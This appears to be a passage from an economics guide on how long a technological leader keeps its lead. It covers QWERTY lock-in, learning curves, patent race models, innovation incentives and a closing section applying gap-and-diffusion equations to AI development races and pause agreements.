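David argued that QWERTY succeeded early because independent teachers taught touch typing on it first. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed this explanation. They argued that rival makers could have trained their own typists, but did not show that any had done so in the years that mattered. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than Dvorak. By contrast, Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its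 French and German variants were highly efficient designs.

The dispute is mainly about whether the better keyboard won, not whether the winner's lead will last. Even if Norman is right, someone who types for an hour each working day would save only about 25 hours a year by switching. Strong's typists needed more than 100 hours to get back to their old speed. Puffert accepts that the losses from switching would outweigh the gains. QWERTY's lead is therefore safe from a rival that is 10 percent better, whether QWERTY first won by luck or on merit.

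Liebowitz and Margolis generalised their criticism in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the sequence of earlier events as well as on present conditions. They divide it into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people failed to choose a better outcome that was known and achievable. They consider only the third a market failure and doubt that it is common, since anyone who can lead the market to a better product stands to profit.

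David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that this definition makes third-degree cases almost impossible, because rational people would already have made any change that benefits everyone after all its costs. David calls a system locked in when it can't leave its present state without an outside shock, however good or bad that state is. This meaning is more useful for judging a lead, because a follower can be shut out in all three of Liebowitz and Margolis's degrees.

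Puffert's strongest example of a costly lock-in is the small coal wagon on British railways. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent a year. But collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War.

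However, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes a laboratory experiment in which groups chose between competing platforms. In 60 rounds, they never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a large head start. This is good evidence that people can coordinate on something better when switching is easy and the group is small. It is much weaker evidence about the coal wagons, where ownership and regulation made coordination difficult.

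Galbraith and Kay (2025) note in *Hidden in plain sight* that an old design can also survive because innovation is slow, which can look like lock-in. If no one has offered a better product, the leader's long dominance is weak evidence of how it would fare against one.

### Ways out of lock-in

Someone who owns the better technology can pay people to adopt it. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 0.1 more to each successive one, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3 each time. Left to themselves, all adopters choose A. Yet 100 adopters would get a total of 1,885 if they all chose B, and only 1,495 if they all chose A. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that B's owner could subsidise the first adopters and recover the money from later ones.

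How well this works depends on how far ahead A is. The table uses Arthur's payoffs and assumes that A's owner does not respond, that another 100 people will adopt, and that B's owner can charge later adopters a price equal to B's full advantage over A.

| Users A already has | Subsidy needed to establish B | Most that B's owner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 948 |
| 30 | 140 | 725 |
| 100 | 435 | 320 |

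An investor could profitably displace A when it has 30 users but not when it has 100, unless many more adopters are still to come. If A's owner also subsidizes adopters, the opportunity ends sooner.

A head start can matter little if it comes before network effects are strong, as the contest between the Betamax and VHS video recorder formats shows. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, according to Liebowitz and Margolis. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling VHS recorders, which could record for four hours against Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues showing that film rental, the main reason to own the same format as other people, became important only after VHS was well ahead; rental shops then helped drive Betamax out of the market.

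A converter weakens lock-in by letting users of one product benefit from users of the other. In the worked example, suppose a converter provides 80 percent of that benefit. A one-user lead is then worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, the barrier rises from 5 to 21, and a head start of 2 wins 55 percent of the time instead of 70. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn (1988) described how rotary converters ended the contest between direct and alternating current by linking the two kinds of electrical system. With perfect conversion there is no barrier, which helps explain why leaders often resist it.

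Users can also keep several products at once, as many people do with AI chatbots. The follower can then gain a user without the leader losing one, and people can try the follower's product without giving up their existing contacts. This works best when each extra product requires little money or effort. It would not have helped a railway, which would have had to lay a second set of rails.

A new generation of technology may restart the contest, but only if the leader's existing users no longer give it an advantage. Cantner and Vannuccini cite work by Luciano Andreozzi suggesting that markets favour new technologies that are compatible with the established one over those that are merely efficient. Microsoft's Windows could run on the hardware people already used for its predecessor, DOS, while switching to Apple's Macintosh meant replacing much of it. Compatibility with old products can therefore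 carry a leader's advantage into the next generation.

Cantner and Vannuccini also describe Ulrich Witt's argument that a newcomer can break lock-in if someone organises a critical mass of users. If the leader in the worked example is 20 users ahead, a large customer that brings 20 users to the follower at once makes the two even, whereas the same 20 people arriving separately would all choose the leader.

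### Cost advantages from experience

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is called a learning curve. As a formula, the cost of the nth unit is

c(n) = c₁·n^(−b)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast costs fall. A 20 percent fall per doubling corresponds to b = 0.32.

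A leader that has made 200 units is one doubling ahead of a follower that has made 100, so its unit costs are 20 percent lower. If each then makes 700 more, their totals are 900 and 800, and the leader's cost advantage shrinks to about 4 percent. If the follower's unit cost started at $100, it would now be about $51, and the leader's would be about $49.

The result is different if the leader makes more of the next 1,400 units.

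| Leader's share of the next 1,400 units | Leader's total | Follower's total | Leader's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 800 | 4% |
| 60% | 1,040 | 660 | 14% |
| 67% | 1,133 | 567 | 20% |
| 75% | 1,250 | 450 | 28% |

The cost advantage grows only if the leader's share of new production is larger than its share of all past production, which was two thirds. If the leader wins 60 percent of new sales, it still outsells its rival, but its cost advantage shrinks.

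The leader's lower costs compound its lead only if buyers are sensitive enough to price. Suppose both firms set prices in proportion to their costs, and each 1 percent cut in the leader's relative price raises its relative sales by ε percent. The ratio of new sales is then the ratio of past output raised to the power b·ε, so b·ε is the attachment exponent γ, with cumulative output as the measure of size. With b at 0.32, the lead compounds if ε is above about 3.1 and decays if it is below. Buyers are probably sensitive enough for memory chips, which are nearly identical across makers, but may not be for products that differ in many ways.

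The effect of experience on costs is easy to overestimate, because cumulative output rises over time along with everything else that lowers costs. In 2001 Peter Thompson re-examined the building of Liberty ships in the Second World War, a classic case of learning by doing, and found that new equipment accounted for much of the improvement that earlier studies had credited to experience. A follower can buy the same equipment, so a lead based on equipment may not last as long as one based on experience.

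### Memory chips and spillovers

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) measured learning among makers of memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. But a firm learned about a third as much from another firm's chip as from one of its own, and it learned as much from foreign firms as from other firms in its own country.

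With spillovers of one third, the leader with 200 units has the equivalent of 233 units of experience and the follower has 167. The leader's cost advantage is 10 percent instead of 20. After each has made 700 more units, the advantage is about 2 percent. Buyers would also have to be about twice as sensitive to price for this lead to compound, with ε above roughly 6.4. Output from other firms narrows the gap further, because both competitors learn from it.

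Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next. The leader in one generation therefore began the next with only a small advantage from experience, though it might still have had more money or better engineers. Someone assessing a chip maker's lead should count experience with the current generation and check how soon the next one will replace it.

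### Strategic pricing and forgetting

Firms that know about the learning curve consider more than their current costs when they set prices. A sale today lowers a firm's future costs and denies the same experience to a rival, so both firms may cut prices to win it. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan modelled this contest in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994). Two firms sell slightly different products to a series of buyers, and each firm's costs stop falling after a certain number of sales.

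Cabral and Riordan call dominance "increasing" when the leader is more likely than the follower to win the next sale. They also define a stronger version, in which the leader's chance rises as its lead grows. Both hold if the firms care very little about future profits, since the firm with lower costs then charges less, and also if they care about future profits almost as much as present ones. In between, the follower sometimes has so much to gain from catching up that it undercuts the leader despite its higher costs.

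Even increasing dominance doesn't last in this model. Because buyers' tastes differ, the follower keeps making occasional sales and eventually reaches the bottom of the learning curve too, which ends the leader's cost advantage. The leader may still earn large profits in the meantime.

Forgetting can erode a head start gained through learning by doing. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), C. Lanier Benkard studied production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed per aircraft rose again when production slowed in the 1970s, which an ordinary learning curve could not explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its accumulated experience each month, or 39 percent a year. Experience with the original model was only partly useful for a later version.

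If a firm forgets 4 percent of its experience each month, half is gone in 17 months unless new production replaces it. Suppose the leader has 200 units of experience, the follower has 100, and each now makes 10 units a month. With a learning rate of 20 percent and no forgetting, the leader's cost advantage after three years is 6 percent. With forgetting, it is 3 percent. But if the leader makes 15 units a month and the follower 5, their experience moves towards 375 and 125 units, which raises the leader's ratio from two to one to three to one. When firms forget quickly, current production matters more than the size of the original head start.

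In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010), David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues added forgetting to a model of price competition. They found that forgetting can turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. A follower that sells rarely may forget as fast as it learns and never reach the bottom of the learning curve, while a leader that sells often keeps its costs low. If forgetting is fast enough, however, neither firm can build up much experience and the two stay close together.

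At some rates of learning and forgetting, the model has several equilibria, which are sets of pricing strategies that are stable once both firms expect them. In some, the firms share the market fairly evenly in the long run. In others, they fight a price war while they are level, and the one that falls behind then largely gives up. To predict whether a lead will last, an analyst may therefore need to know how the follower sets its prices after it loses ground, as well as how fast the two firms learn and forget.

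## Compare what the leader and the follower gain from investing

Loyal customers and low costs protect a leader only while its product is worth buying. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter described "creative destruction", in which new products and methods keep displacing old ones and the firms that depend on them. He also thought large firms with some market power were well placed to do research, in which case leaders might develop many of the new products themselves. Whether the leader or a follower develops the next product depends largely on how much each would gain from it.

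Suppose the leader is an incumbent that earns 10 a year from its existing product and would earn 12 with a better one. The follower is an entrant that earns nothing now. If the entrant had the better product, it would earn 5 and the incumbent's profit would fall to 4. These figures leave out the cost of research.

| | Gain if no one else would develop the product | Gain if the other firm would otherwise develop it |
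|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Entrant | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The incumbent gains less than the entrant if its position is safe and more if it is not.

### The replacement effect

A safe incumbent gains only 2 because most of the new product's profit replaces profit it was already earning. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), and the economist Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect. Arrow compared a monopoly in which only the monopolist can invent with a competitive industry in which an inventor can charge every producer a royalty, rather than comparing two rivals in one market.

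For example, suppose customers buy 20 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 14 to make. A monopolist charges 17, sells 3 units and earns 9. If an invention cuts the cost to 12, the monopolist's profit rises to 16, a gain of 7. Competing producers would sell 6 units at a price of 14, so an inventor could collect a royalty of 2 on each and earn 12.

If the invention cuts the cost to 6 instead, its owner would charge 13, which is below the old unit cost. Arrow called such an invention drastic, because the old method no longer limits the new one's price. The inventor earns 49, while the monopolist gains 40. Arrow showed that the monopolist always gains less. The difference between their gains grows with the size of the invention until it equals the monopolist's old profit, here 9, but the ratio of the inventor's gain to the monopolist's shrinks, in this case from 1.7 to 1.2. The replacement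 effect therefore weakens a monopolist's motive proportionally more for small improvements than for large ones.

The result holds less generally for new products than for cheaper methods. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that competing firms with distinctive products also have profits to lose. A monopolist that sells both an old and a new product can also charge different customers different prices. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, cite earlier research showing that a monopolist can gain more than a competitor from a product that suits different tastes.

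Arrow's argument also assumes the inventor can license the invention. If other firms can discover the same method independently, each firm benefits only on the units it makes. A process that saves $1 a unit is then worth $2 million a year to a leader that makes 2 million units and $1 million to a follower that makes half as many. Gilbert found modest evidence that such process improvements are more profitable for large businesses, but little evidence that monopoly promotes innovation in new products. An analyst should therefore ask whether the next step is a cheaper process or a new product, and whether its inventor could license it to others.

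### The efficiency effect

An incumbent whose position is at risk should compare the 12 it would earn with the new product to the 4 it would earn if the entrant had it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982 with a model in which the two firms bid for a patent as if at an auction. The entrant will pay up to 5, and the incumbent will pay up to 8, the difference between 12 and 4. The incumbent wins with a bid just above 5 and keeps about 7, which is better than 4. It might leave the invention unused, since much of the patent's value to it comes from keeping the entrant out.

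Economists call this the efficiency effect, and it arises because a monopolist usually earns more than two competitors earn together. In the example, total profit is 12 if the incumbent wins and 9 if the entrant does, so the incumbent has 3 more at stake than the entrant. The effect reverses if the firms can share the market without competing away much profit. If the incumbent would still earn 8 alongside the entrant, it would have only 4 at stake, compared with the entrant's 5.

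*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) examines how well the result holds when the model changes. Suppose the entrant could enter the market with either of two patents. The incumbent would have to buy both, at 5 each, to protect a stake of 8, so it would do better to let the entrant in. A leader can therefore block one route into its market more easily than several, and new routes may keep appearing after it blocks the first.

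Having several incumbents also weakens the effect. If two incumbents would share the benefit of keeping an entrant out, each has an incentive to let the other pay. If each has 4 at stake, neither would outbid an entrant with 5 at stake, although together they could. They can solve this problem with a joint venture, but in Vickers's model they form one only if the patent does not offer a major cost improvement.

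Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. An entrant with the patent could sell it to the incumbent for, say, 6.5, and both would be better off than if they competed. Winning is then worth 6.5 to each firm, because the entrant receives the payment and the incumbent avoids making it. With equal stakes, the firm that is better at research wins the patent, but the incumbent keeps its monopoly either way.

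Gilbert and Newbery replied that if firms could trade patents, they could also trade the staff and equipment needed for research, so the incumbent could buy those instead. Vickers thought their original argument held in most cases, because competition authorities would probably block the sale of a patent that preserved a monopoly. He also expected that in many industries incumbents would be at least as good at research as entrants, though an oil company might not have the advantage in nuclear power.

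The auction is also unrealistic because only the winner pays its bid, whereas firms that lose a real research race don't get their money back. If neither firm can recover what it spends, the incumbent's spending depends on who commits first. An incumbent that goes first has to spend 5 to deter the entrant. If the entrant goes first, it spends nothing, because it knows the incumbent would spend up to 8 to beat it, and the incumbent then gets the product for almost nothing.

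### When discovery is uncertain

Jennifer Reinganum (1983) replaced the auction with a race in which spending buys only a chance of discovery. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one firm succeeds. Spending a little less on research makes it less likely to win, but also makes its old profit last longer on average. The entrant has no old profit to prolong, so it lacks this reason to spend less.

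In the running example, the incumbent's stake now lies between 2 and 8. Let z be the entrant's rate of discovery per year and r the discount rate, which is how much less a firm values profits for each year it has to wait. If the profits continue for ever, the incumbent's stake in Reinganum's model is

stake = (2r + 8z)/(r + z)

When the entrant is unlikely to succeed soon, z is small and the incumbent's stake is close to 2, as in Arrow's argument. The stake rises toward 8 as the entrant becomes more likely to succeed soon. It equals the entrant's stake of 5 when z equals r, so with a discount rate of 10 percent, the incumbent invests more than the entrant only if the entrant's discovery rate is above 10 percent a year.

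The result changes if the new product is drastic, making the old one worthless. Suppose whichever firm has the new product earns 12 and the other earns nothing. The entrant then has 12 at stake, while the incumbent has between 2 and 12. The incumbent always has less at stake, so it invests less, and the entrant is more likely to discover the product first. Reinganum proved this for drastic innovations and showed that it also holds for some nearly drastic ones.

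The table applies the model to both versions of the example, with a discount rate of 10 percent and research costs that rise with the square of the effort.

| Research costs | Average wait, original example | Incumbent first | Average wait, drastic product | Incumbent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 years | 55% | 0.6 years | 48% |
| 4 times as high | 5 years | 50% | 2.6 years | 45% |
| 20 times as high | 27 years | 39% | 13 years | 33% |

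Distant discoveries favour the entrant in both versions. In the original example, the incumbent is the favourite only when the next product is close.

Reinganum concluded that uncertainty explained why her result differed from Gilbert and Newbery's. Vickers thought this overstated the role of uncertainty, because the two models also differ in who moves first. Gilbert and Newbery constructed a race in which research involved no uncertainty, yet the challenger was more likely to win because both firms had to choose their spending at the same time. Even when discovery is uncertain, an incumbent that could commit first to a large research programme might deter an entrant. It therefore helps to check whether the leader has made commitments that would be expensive to reverse, such as a finished laboratory or long equipment contracts.

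Vickers also extended the race to an endless series of inventions, each of which earns its owner the same profit until the next one replaces it. The leader does no research, because winning would only give it what it already has, so every new invention brings a new leader. A leader has a reason to invest here only if the next product is worth more to it than its current one.

### Evidence from hard disk drives

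The disk drive industry is a good place to look for these effects because it went through several product generations and many of its leaders failed. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Mitsuru Igami (2017) used data on manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to study the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Firms that made the older drives adopted the new ones more slowly than entrants did, and Igami wanted to know whether these incumbents lacked the ability or the motive to switch sooner.

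Nobody can observe a firm's motives directly, so Igami estimated a model of customer demand, production costs and firms' decisions about when to innovate, then used it to simulate what would have happened without particular motives. He found that incumbents had a substantial cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to innovate before they did. But the new drives would have taken sales from the incumbents' old ones. This replacement effect outweighed the efficiency effect and accounted for at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants.

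The 57 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that firms looked ahead and understood their rivals' choices. It also comes from a case in which the new product competed closely with the old one. A leader whose next product would reach different customers has less to lose from introducing it.

*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three other studies, by Khanna, by Lerner, and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, in which trailing firms also showed signs of trying to catch up. Josh Lerner's study (1997) also covered disk drives, from 1971 to 1988, and found that firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate. This is weaker evidence about incentives than Igami's, because a trailing firm can improve its product just by matching what the leader already sells. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern if some firms were behind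 only because of bad luck.

### Races with several steps

Most new technologies take more than one step to develop, so competing firms can see who is ahead and adjust their effort. A follower that thinks it will probably lose may cut its spending or give up, which economists call the discouragement effect. The leader can then slow down without losing its lead.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can be enough to win. In its first model, two firms pay the same fixed amount for each day of research, and each firm's daily chance of success rises with its experience. The race is profitable for one firm alone, but not if both keep going. One firm starts slightly earlier, so it always has more experience.

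The leader is the first to reach the point where continuing would be profitable even against a rival. From then on it will never quit, so the follower would lose money by staying. Both can foresee this from the start, so the follower never enters, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

This extreme result requires a prize too small for both firms to expect a profit, since otherwise neither has to quit. It also requires that the follower cannot overtake, or leapfrog, the leader in experience. When Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, a lucky follower could finish the first stage before the leader, and the former leader might then quit. Both firms could therefore compete for a while even when the prize was too small for both to expect a profit.

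A follower can also leapfrog if the leader is slow to notice its progress. In another of their models, each firm sees its rival's progress only at the end of each period. Suppose the prize is worth 12, and a firm can take one step per period at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 2.5. If the leader has one step left and the follower two, the follower quits three times in four and otherwise takes two steps to try to draw level. To guard against this, the leader takes two steps instead of one 58 percent of the time.

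Before that period, the leader's position is worth 9.5 and the follower's is worth nothing. If the firms were level with one step left, each position would be worth 3.5. A follower two or more steps behind quits immediately, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. If the firms learn of each other's progress twice as quickly, the follower competes only when its lag is half as large. In this model, secrecy protects the follower, and a leader is much safer if it can monitor its rival closely.

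The outcome also depends on how much winning is worth to each firm. In a 1985 article, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race in which the firms take turns deciding how far to advance. A firm that is far enough ahead makes its rival give up, but how far is enough depends on each firm's position, efficiency and discount rate, and on the value it places on the prize. If the prize were worth 8 to an incumbent and 5 to an entrant, the incumbent could force the entrant out even from further behind.

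In those models, effort produces progress with certainty. Vickers also solved a race in which effort raises only the chance of completing the next step. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), which he wrote with Harris, developed this approach further. The follower no longer quits, because it could always get lucky. The table gives Vickers's results for races with up to three steps left. The effort levels assume a prize worth 1, and the last column shows the leader's chance of winning if both firms always worked equally hard.

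| Steps left: leader, follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Chance with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 75% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 88% |
| 2, 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% | 69% |

The firms work hardest when they are level and close to the finish. A follower that falls behind cuts its effort more than the leader does, which makes the lead safer. But this discouragement adds only 5 to 9 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning in these races. Most of the leader's advantage comes from having fewer steps left.

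Vickers found that falling behind discourages a firm more in a version like a tug-of-war, where a firm wins by getting a set number of steps ahead. A firm works half as hard when it is one step behind as when it is level, and an eighth as hard when it is two steps behind. A leader two steps ahead is four times as likely as the follower to take the next step. To judge whether a real follower will give up, an analyst needs to know whether the race has a finish line that the follower could still reach first, and how much luck each step involves.

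### Whether the gap grows over many rounds

Most competition continues after one product has won. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the gap between two firms that keep investing tends to widen or narrow. In their model, each firm's effort moves the gap in its own favour, and chance also moves it. They found that the gap tends to move towards where the firms' combined profit is larger, though differences in the cost of effort can move it the other way. This extends the rule from the running example, where the incumbent had more at stake because total profit was 12 if it won and 9 if it lost.

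Combined profit depends on how fiercely the firms compete for customers. Vickers's thesis considers two firms that make the same product at different costs and want a patent on a process cheaper than either firm's. Suppose customers buy 30 − p units at price p, the leader's unit cost is 10, the follower's is 12 and the new process would cut the cost to 8. If the firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, the patent is worth about 42 to the follower and 39 to the leader, so the follower wins it and takes the lead. If they compete by undercutting each other's prices, the patent is worth 40 to the follower and 72 to the leader, so the leader wins it and moves further ahead.

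Price competition favours the leader here because rivals with similar costs leave each other almost no profit, while a large cost advantage lets the leader charge more. The result also depends on the size of the existing gap and of the next step. If the follower's cost were 14 and the new process cut it to 7, the leader would value the patent slightly more than the follower would, even if the firms chose quantities instead of prices. Fierce price competition reduces profits while the firms are close, but it can also make the gap more likely to grow.

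In Vickers's case, the winner of the patent moves straight to the front. Philippe Aghion, Harris, Peter Howitt and Vickers (2001), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, instead assumed that a follower must draw level before it can overtake. Suppose a leader earns 12, a follower earns nothing and two level firms earn 5 each. Moving ahead from level is then worth 7, and drawing level from behind is worth 5. If tougher competition cuts each level firm's profit to 1, moving ahead is worth 11 and drawing level is worth only 1.

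Level rivals invest most, and they invest more as competition gets tougher, because a lead lets them escape it. Followers invest less, because drawing level brings them little reward. Tough competition therefore tends to make ties short and leads long. The result depends on the profit that the firms would earn if they were level. Prices in similar markets with two evenly matched firms can give an idea of that profit.

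In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Aghion and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that innovation across industries first rises with competition and then falls. At low levels of competition, many industries have evenly matched firms, and more competition pushes them to invest. At high levels, most industries have a clear leader and a follower with little reason to catch up. They tested this on 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by low profit margins.

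The data showed the predicted inverted U, and it was steeper in industries where firms had similar levels of technology. Successful innovation can itself raise profit margins, so the team also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the creation of the European single market.

Later studies have not found the same curve everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American firms and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. Juan Correa (2012) found a break in the British data in the early 1980s, when the United States set up a specialist appeals court for patents. More competition went with more innovation before the break, and there was no relationship after it. Igami and Kosuke Uetake (2020) studied the disk drive industry, where about a dozen firms merged or closed until three were left, and found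 that innovation levelled off as the number of firms rose.

The inverted U is therefore too uncertain to forecast innovation in any one industry. Even a reliable curve would predict only total innovation, not whether the leader or the follower will do it. The step-by-step model's prediction about level firms and followers is more useful for judging a lead, and the gap between two firms' products is often easier to measure than the competitiveness of their industry.

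### Models of AI research races

Two groups of researchers have recently applied these ideas to AI, and each changes one standard assumption. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that use AI for part of their research. Each successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. AI helps a firm combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps the firm's rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner.

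Faster displacement by rivals can greatly reduce the value of winning. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a product that earns 12 a year is worth 60 if rivals displace it after ten years on average, but 20 if they do so after two. Bazzichi and colleagues find that, under some conditions, firms aim for more radical innovations as they automate more of their research, then for smaller ones once automation passes a threshold. Their model doesn't distinguish leaders from followers, so it can't show which would win, but it suggests that a leader's current profits become a poorer guide to the value of its lead as research speeds up.

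*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. The follower can therefore catch up without adding to the risk, while the leader increases it with every further step. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the follower always advances at full speed, and the leader stops at a certain distance beyond the safe level until safety research or its rival catches up.

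This reverses the discouragement effect, since the follower keeps going and the leader holds back. If the risk is low, both firms advance at full speed forever and the gap between them stays the same. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In the 1983 model that Fudenberg co-wrote, secrecy gave the follower a chance to catch up unnoticed. In the new model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which a firm that stops can never restart, has a similar result. If each firm is too slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

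The follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* never gives up, partly because development costs it nothing. Real AI developers spend heavily on each step, so a follower that doubts it can recover the money might drop out, leaving the leader with no rival to wait for.

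## Estimate how fast followers learn from the leader

A follower that can't afford the leader's research budget may still keep up by learning from the leader. It can read what the leader publishes, take its products apart, hire its staff, or just find out that an approach works, as Davidson noted of OpenAI's o1. Such a follower can look like a strong rival, but it slows down as it runs out of things to learn from the leader.

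### The gap equation

Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed v. The follower advances at speed a through its own research, and learning from the leader closes a fraction δ of the absolute gap G per unit of time. This fraction is the diffusion rate. The leader's progress widens the gap and the follower's narrows it, so

dG/dt = v − a − δG

The gap stops changing when the amount the follower learns, δG, equals v − a. This gives a resting gap of

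G* = (v − a)/δ

Replacing v − a with δG* turns the equation into dG/dt = −δ(G − G*), so the distance from the resting gap decays exponentially:

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*)·e^(−δt)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. Half of any distance from the resting gap disappears in a time of ln(2)/δ.

In the running example the leader has 2 units and the follower 1, so the gap G is 1. If a is 0.05 units a month and δ is 0.1 per month, the follower gains 0.05 units a month from its own research and 0.1 by learning from the leader, or 0.15 in all. If the leader also gains 0.15 a month, the gap stays at 1 and the calendar lag is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 months. If a lucky discovery put the leader 2 units ahead, half of the extra unit would be gone in about seven months.

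Copying alone never takes the follower past the leader. The follower overtakes only if its own research rate, a, is higher than the leader's rate of progress, v. For a quantity that grows exponentially, an analyst should count levels in doublings. A leader with twice the follower's level is one doubling ahead, and a steady gap means the ratio between their levels stays the same.

Diffusion limits the lead only if the follower learns faster the further behind it is. If the follower could absorb no more than 0.08 units a month, however far behind it was, its top speed would be 0.13 units a month. If the leader moved at 0.15, the lead would grow without limit.

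### Catch-up time after a halt

If the leader stops, v is zero and the gap shrinks at speed a + δG. The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ

In the example, T is ln(3)/0.1, or about 11 months, although the follower is only 6.7 months behind. It closes the first half of the gap in about four months and needs seven more for the second half, because its speed falls from 0.15 to 0.05 as there is less left to copy.

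The table shows where the lead settles for different leader speeds, with a and δ unchanged.

| Leader's speed (v) | Resting gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.15 | 1 | 6.7 months | 11 months |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 8.3 months | 17.9 months |
| 0.60 | 5.5 | 9.2 months | 24.8 months |

Once the gap has settled, the calendar lag is (1 − a/v)/δ, so it can't exceed 1/δ, or 10 months here, however fast the leader moves. The catch-up time is ln(v/a)/δ, which has no upper limit as the leader's speed v increases. A leader that speeds up can therefore pause for longer than its calendar lag suggests before followers catch up.

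If v and a both double while δ stays the same, the lag first dips to about four and a half months, because the old gap takes less time to cover at the new speed. The gap eventually doubles too, and the lag returns to its original length. This temporary dip is a milder version of the shrinkage in Kokotajlo's corrected argument. If δ also doubles, the lag and the catch-up time both halve permanently. Whether faster research shortens leads therefore depends largely on whether followers also learn from the leader faster.

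You can't tell from a steady lag how much the follower copies. A follower that has stayed 6.7 months behind for years may be copying at the rates in the example, or it may be matching the leader's speed entirely through its own research. If the leader halted, the follower that copies would need 11 months to catch up, and the one relying on its own research would need only 6.7.

An analyst can tell them apart by comparing the follower's speed when the gap was different sizes. That speed is a + δG, so plotting it against G gives a line with slope δ and intercept a. If a follower moves at 0.15 when the gap is 1 and at 0.10 when the gap is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and a is 0.05. The method overstates δ if the follower also spends more on its own research when it is further behind.

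### Gan's model of an AI leader and follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the gap equation to two AI powers and asks how long the leader could pause, alone or by agreement. Progress runs from 0, a system that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers this distance in 18 months, but the second half takes only about three months, because better models speed up research and computing power doubles every six months. The follower's own research speeds up for the same reasons, but its learning from the leader still closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month.

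Gan starts from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The follower is six months behind, and it would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. If speeds are constant, the ratio of these two times shows how much the follower relies on copying. Let u be the follower's speed from learning divided by its speed from its own research, δG/a. Then

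catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

A ratio of 2 requires a u of about 3.9, so learning from the leader supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, the share is 81 percent at the start and δ is 10.6 percent a month. The follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date.

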